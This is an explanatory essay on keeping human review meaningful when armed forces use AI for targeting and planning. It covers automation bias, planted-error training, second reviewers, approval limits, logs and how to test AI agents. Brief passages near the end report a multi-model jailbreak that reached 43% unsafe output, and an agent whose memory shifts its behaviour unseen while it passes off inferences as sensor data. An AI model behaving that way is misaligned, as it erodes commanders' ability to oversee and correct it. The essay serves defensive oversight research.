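Trainers can have people practice on a system with deliberate errors built in. *Check the box!*, a study of software that screens job applicants, cites earlier experiments in which people who met errors during training checked more of the advice afterwards. A warning may also help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had received a warning reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. But the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong, and people who notice that a system makes errors can still follow much of its wrong advice.

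*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, even in experts. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, but their training was not randomly assigned, so it may not explain the difference. The findings are compatible if training reduces the bias without removing it.

Trainers also have to choose a realistic error rate. If half of the recommendations in training are wrong, officers may learn to ignore a system that will be right 97% of the time in use.

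An armed force could also mix a few known errors into reviewers' ordinary work. The 1993 experiment gives some reason to expect that varying reliability would keep reviewers alert, and the force would learn how many bad recommendations they catch. If one item in 20 were planted, checking the planted items would take about 5% of reviewers' time. Someone would have to remove every planted target before it could reach a pilot.

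Training must also keep up with software changes. Boeing added software to the 737 Max without explaining it well to pilots. The pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed they would, and the crashes of 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Rapid military adoption of AI could create a similar problem. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* warns that shorter deployment cycles leave operators with less training and fewer rehearsed scenarios.

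### Judging first and seeing the evidence

A reviewer could commit to a judgment before seeing the software's answer. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports experiments in which people compared faces and did much worse when the AI was wrong. It also cites preliminary evidence that people over-rely on AI less if they decide first and treat its answer as a second opinion.

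This method is slow because the reviewer has to do most of the analysis. Reviewing forty targets at ten minutes each would take nearly seven hours. A headquarters could reserve the method for strikes near civilians or for choosing between complete plans.

It can't use the method to search 10,000 vehicles for launchers, because the software's purpose is to spare people from looking at most of them. Random checks of discarded items work badly when the important ones are rare. In the river example, the detector discarded about 9,880 vehicles, including two launchers. A random sample of 100 would have a 2% chance of including at least one launcher. Reviewers would probably do better to examine vehicles that fell just below the detector's threshold.

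For items that reach the screen, showing what a recommendation is based on seems more useful than showing a confidence score. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested both in a simulated task with uncrewed vehicles. Showing the basis helped people use the automation correctly, but showing confidence improved neither accuracy nor decision time. However, the participants had no other task, and earlier experiments found that graded warnings could help people doing two tasks at once.

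In the Israeli experiments, extra information closed the gap between how often officers approved AI recommendations and how often they approved human ones, but this does not prove that they caught more mistakes. For the barn at the river, a dated drone image and a note that sources conflict would give the analyst something to check, unlike the figure 0.91 alone. Opening three sources for each target, at 30 seconds per source, would add an hour to the review of a forty-target list.

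More information can also overwhelm people. Before Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, the crew faced so many alerts that they struggled to recognise that the aircraft had stalled. A useful display would show a reviewer the few facts most likely to reverse a decision, such as the age of an image.

### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each independently catch half of the mistakes, only a quarter get through. But reviewers who look at the same screen are rarely that independent. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found automation bias in teams as well as individuals, and the Vincennes crew made a wrong identification even though the Navy involves several sailors in the process.

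A second reviewer needs different evidence from the first and should not know what the first decided. At Minab, another officer reading the same outdated record would probably have approved the target too. The two reviewers can work at the same time, so adding a second mainly requires more staff. If they disagree, someone also has to resolve the disagreement before the strike.

### Limits on the number of approvals

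*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites research on people supervising vehicles and robots. Supervisors did worse when each had to watch several machines under time pressure, and the time available often predicted successful intervention better than experience did. However, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that neither interruptions nor harder tasks increased clinicians' automation-bias errors. Lighter workloads may therefore help less than expected when checking requires careful thought.

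Limiting how many targets each person can review reduces speed more directly than any other measure. At ten minutes per target, one person can review 48 targets in an eight-hour shift, so a headquarters that wants 96 reviewed in that time needs a second reviewer. A daily limit also needs a minimum time per target, because at 20 seconds each, the same person could approve all 48 in 16 minutes. The rule also has to specify what happens to targets that nobody has time to review. Letting them lapse reduces the number of strikes, but approving them automatically would defeat the purpose of review.

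### Logs and named responsibility

A 99% approval rate could mean that the software is excellent or that the reviewer has stopped reading the recommendations. Richard and colleagues want armed forces to record how often operators reject a recommendation and why. Reviewers should also give a short reason for each approval, so that rejecting a target doesn't take more work than approving one. If each reason took one minute to write, 40 decisions would take an extra 40 minutes.

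Logs help only if somebody acts on them. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* recommends appointing responsible-AI officers in military units to document system flaws and users' mistakes and report incidents to a higher authority, much as the armed forces already do with accidents. The Patriot's developers could have learned from such reports how long crews were leaving the computer on. But the reports would do little to help the people in the next strike unless they reached other units quickly.

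Civilian research on decision aids suggests that emphasising users' accountability can reduce automation bias. Naming one accountable person for each engagement, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend, takes almost no time, but an officer with 20 seconds per target still cannot check more thoroughly. Personal liability might even encourage deference to the machine, since the officer can easily cite its recommendation as a defence. Accountability is more likely to improve review if it also covers the commander who sets the pace and the official who accepted the test results.

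### Can people still plan without the software?

Air France 447 is also a warning about lost skills. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot switched off, and the crew stalled the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues describe a concern that Airbus's protective automation had made pilots too dependent on it. Automation has made flying safer overall, but it gives pilots fewer chances to practise taking over in difficult conditions. One crash cannot show how much skill pilots had lost, especially since confusing alerts also contributed to it.

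Planning staffs could have the same problem. Officers who no longer write courses of action may be slow to do so when jamming cuts off the software, and they may be worse at noticing what its drafts leave out. A headquarters could hold a full planning exercise without AI every few months and have outsiders score the results to see whether the staff was getting worse. The exercise would take days of staff time, but it would not slow wartime decisions.

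### How should armed forces test AI agents?

An AI agent pursues a goal through many steps, choosing its own sources and tools. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of agents meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing and oversight. Richard and colleagues examined 240 testing practices, mostly from American, British and NATO documents, and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which are less likely to hold for agents.

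An agent with a memory, for example, can change without an update, but testers usually assume that their results remain valid until someone changes the system. In one scenario in the paper, an agent maintains a picture of ships at sea for successive watches. It passes on its own inferences together with the sensor observations, and the next officer can't tell them apart. Because the software version is the same, nothing prompts a new test.

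Richard and colleagues think current methods cannot support a broad claim that an agent is safe. They recommend narrower claims, such as that the agent performs one defined role under stated conditions. Testers should repeat the same task to measure how much results vary. They should also examine the agent's steps as well as its final answer, because a plan that looks sound can still contain an unsafe action or a badly chosen source. Before a high-consequence action takes effect, software should check it against fixed rules.

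Agents that work together need to be tested together. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which a malicious user obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, although each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. After deployment, an armed force could keep an unchanged copy of the tested system, give it some of the same inputs as the working version, and compare the results. It would also set the conditions under which test evidence expires and name who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

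These proposals rest mainly on public documents, a dozen interviews and reasoning about how agents work. Richard and colleagues did not test a fielded system, and many of the methods they discuss remain unproven in command systems.

### Oversight between human decisions

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to plan a river crossing and gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 18% of its plans will contain at least one error. Spending five minutes checking each step would take 100 minutes. Checking only the finished plan would be faster, but the staff might never learn that in step four the agent assumed the northern bridge was closed.

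Human checkpoints at a few important steps would be a reasonable compromise. The commander could approve the goal, the main assumptions and the limits on what the agent may do. The software would then block any request to a real unit or addition to the target list until a staff officer approved it. Three ten-minute checks would add half an hour. Between checks, a person could watch the agent and stop it, but only if its steps were slow and clear enough to follow.

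Checkpoints could also replace the conversations that staff no longer have when agents do the planning. In another of the paper's scenarios, separate agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each produces a valid plan, but the plans are based on different timelines. Human staff might have discovered the conflict by talking to each other, so at least one checkpoint should require people to compare the assumptions behind the plans.

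Nobody yet knows how well officers would do this. Richard and colleagues did not assess methods for testing human supervision, which would require experiments with people. They call this the largest gap in the field. Researchers could start by planting a false assumption in an agent's early steps, then recording how many officers find it at the next checkpoint and how long they take.
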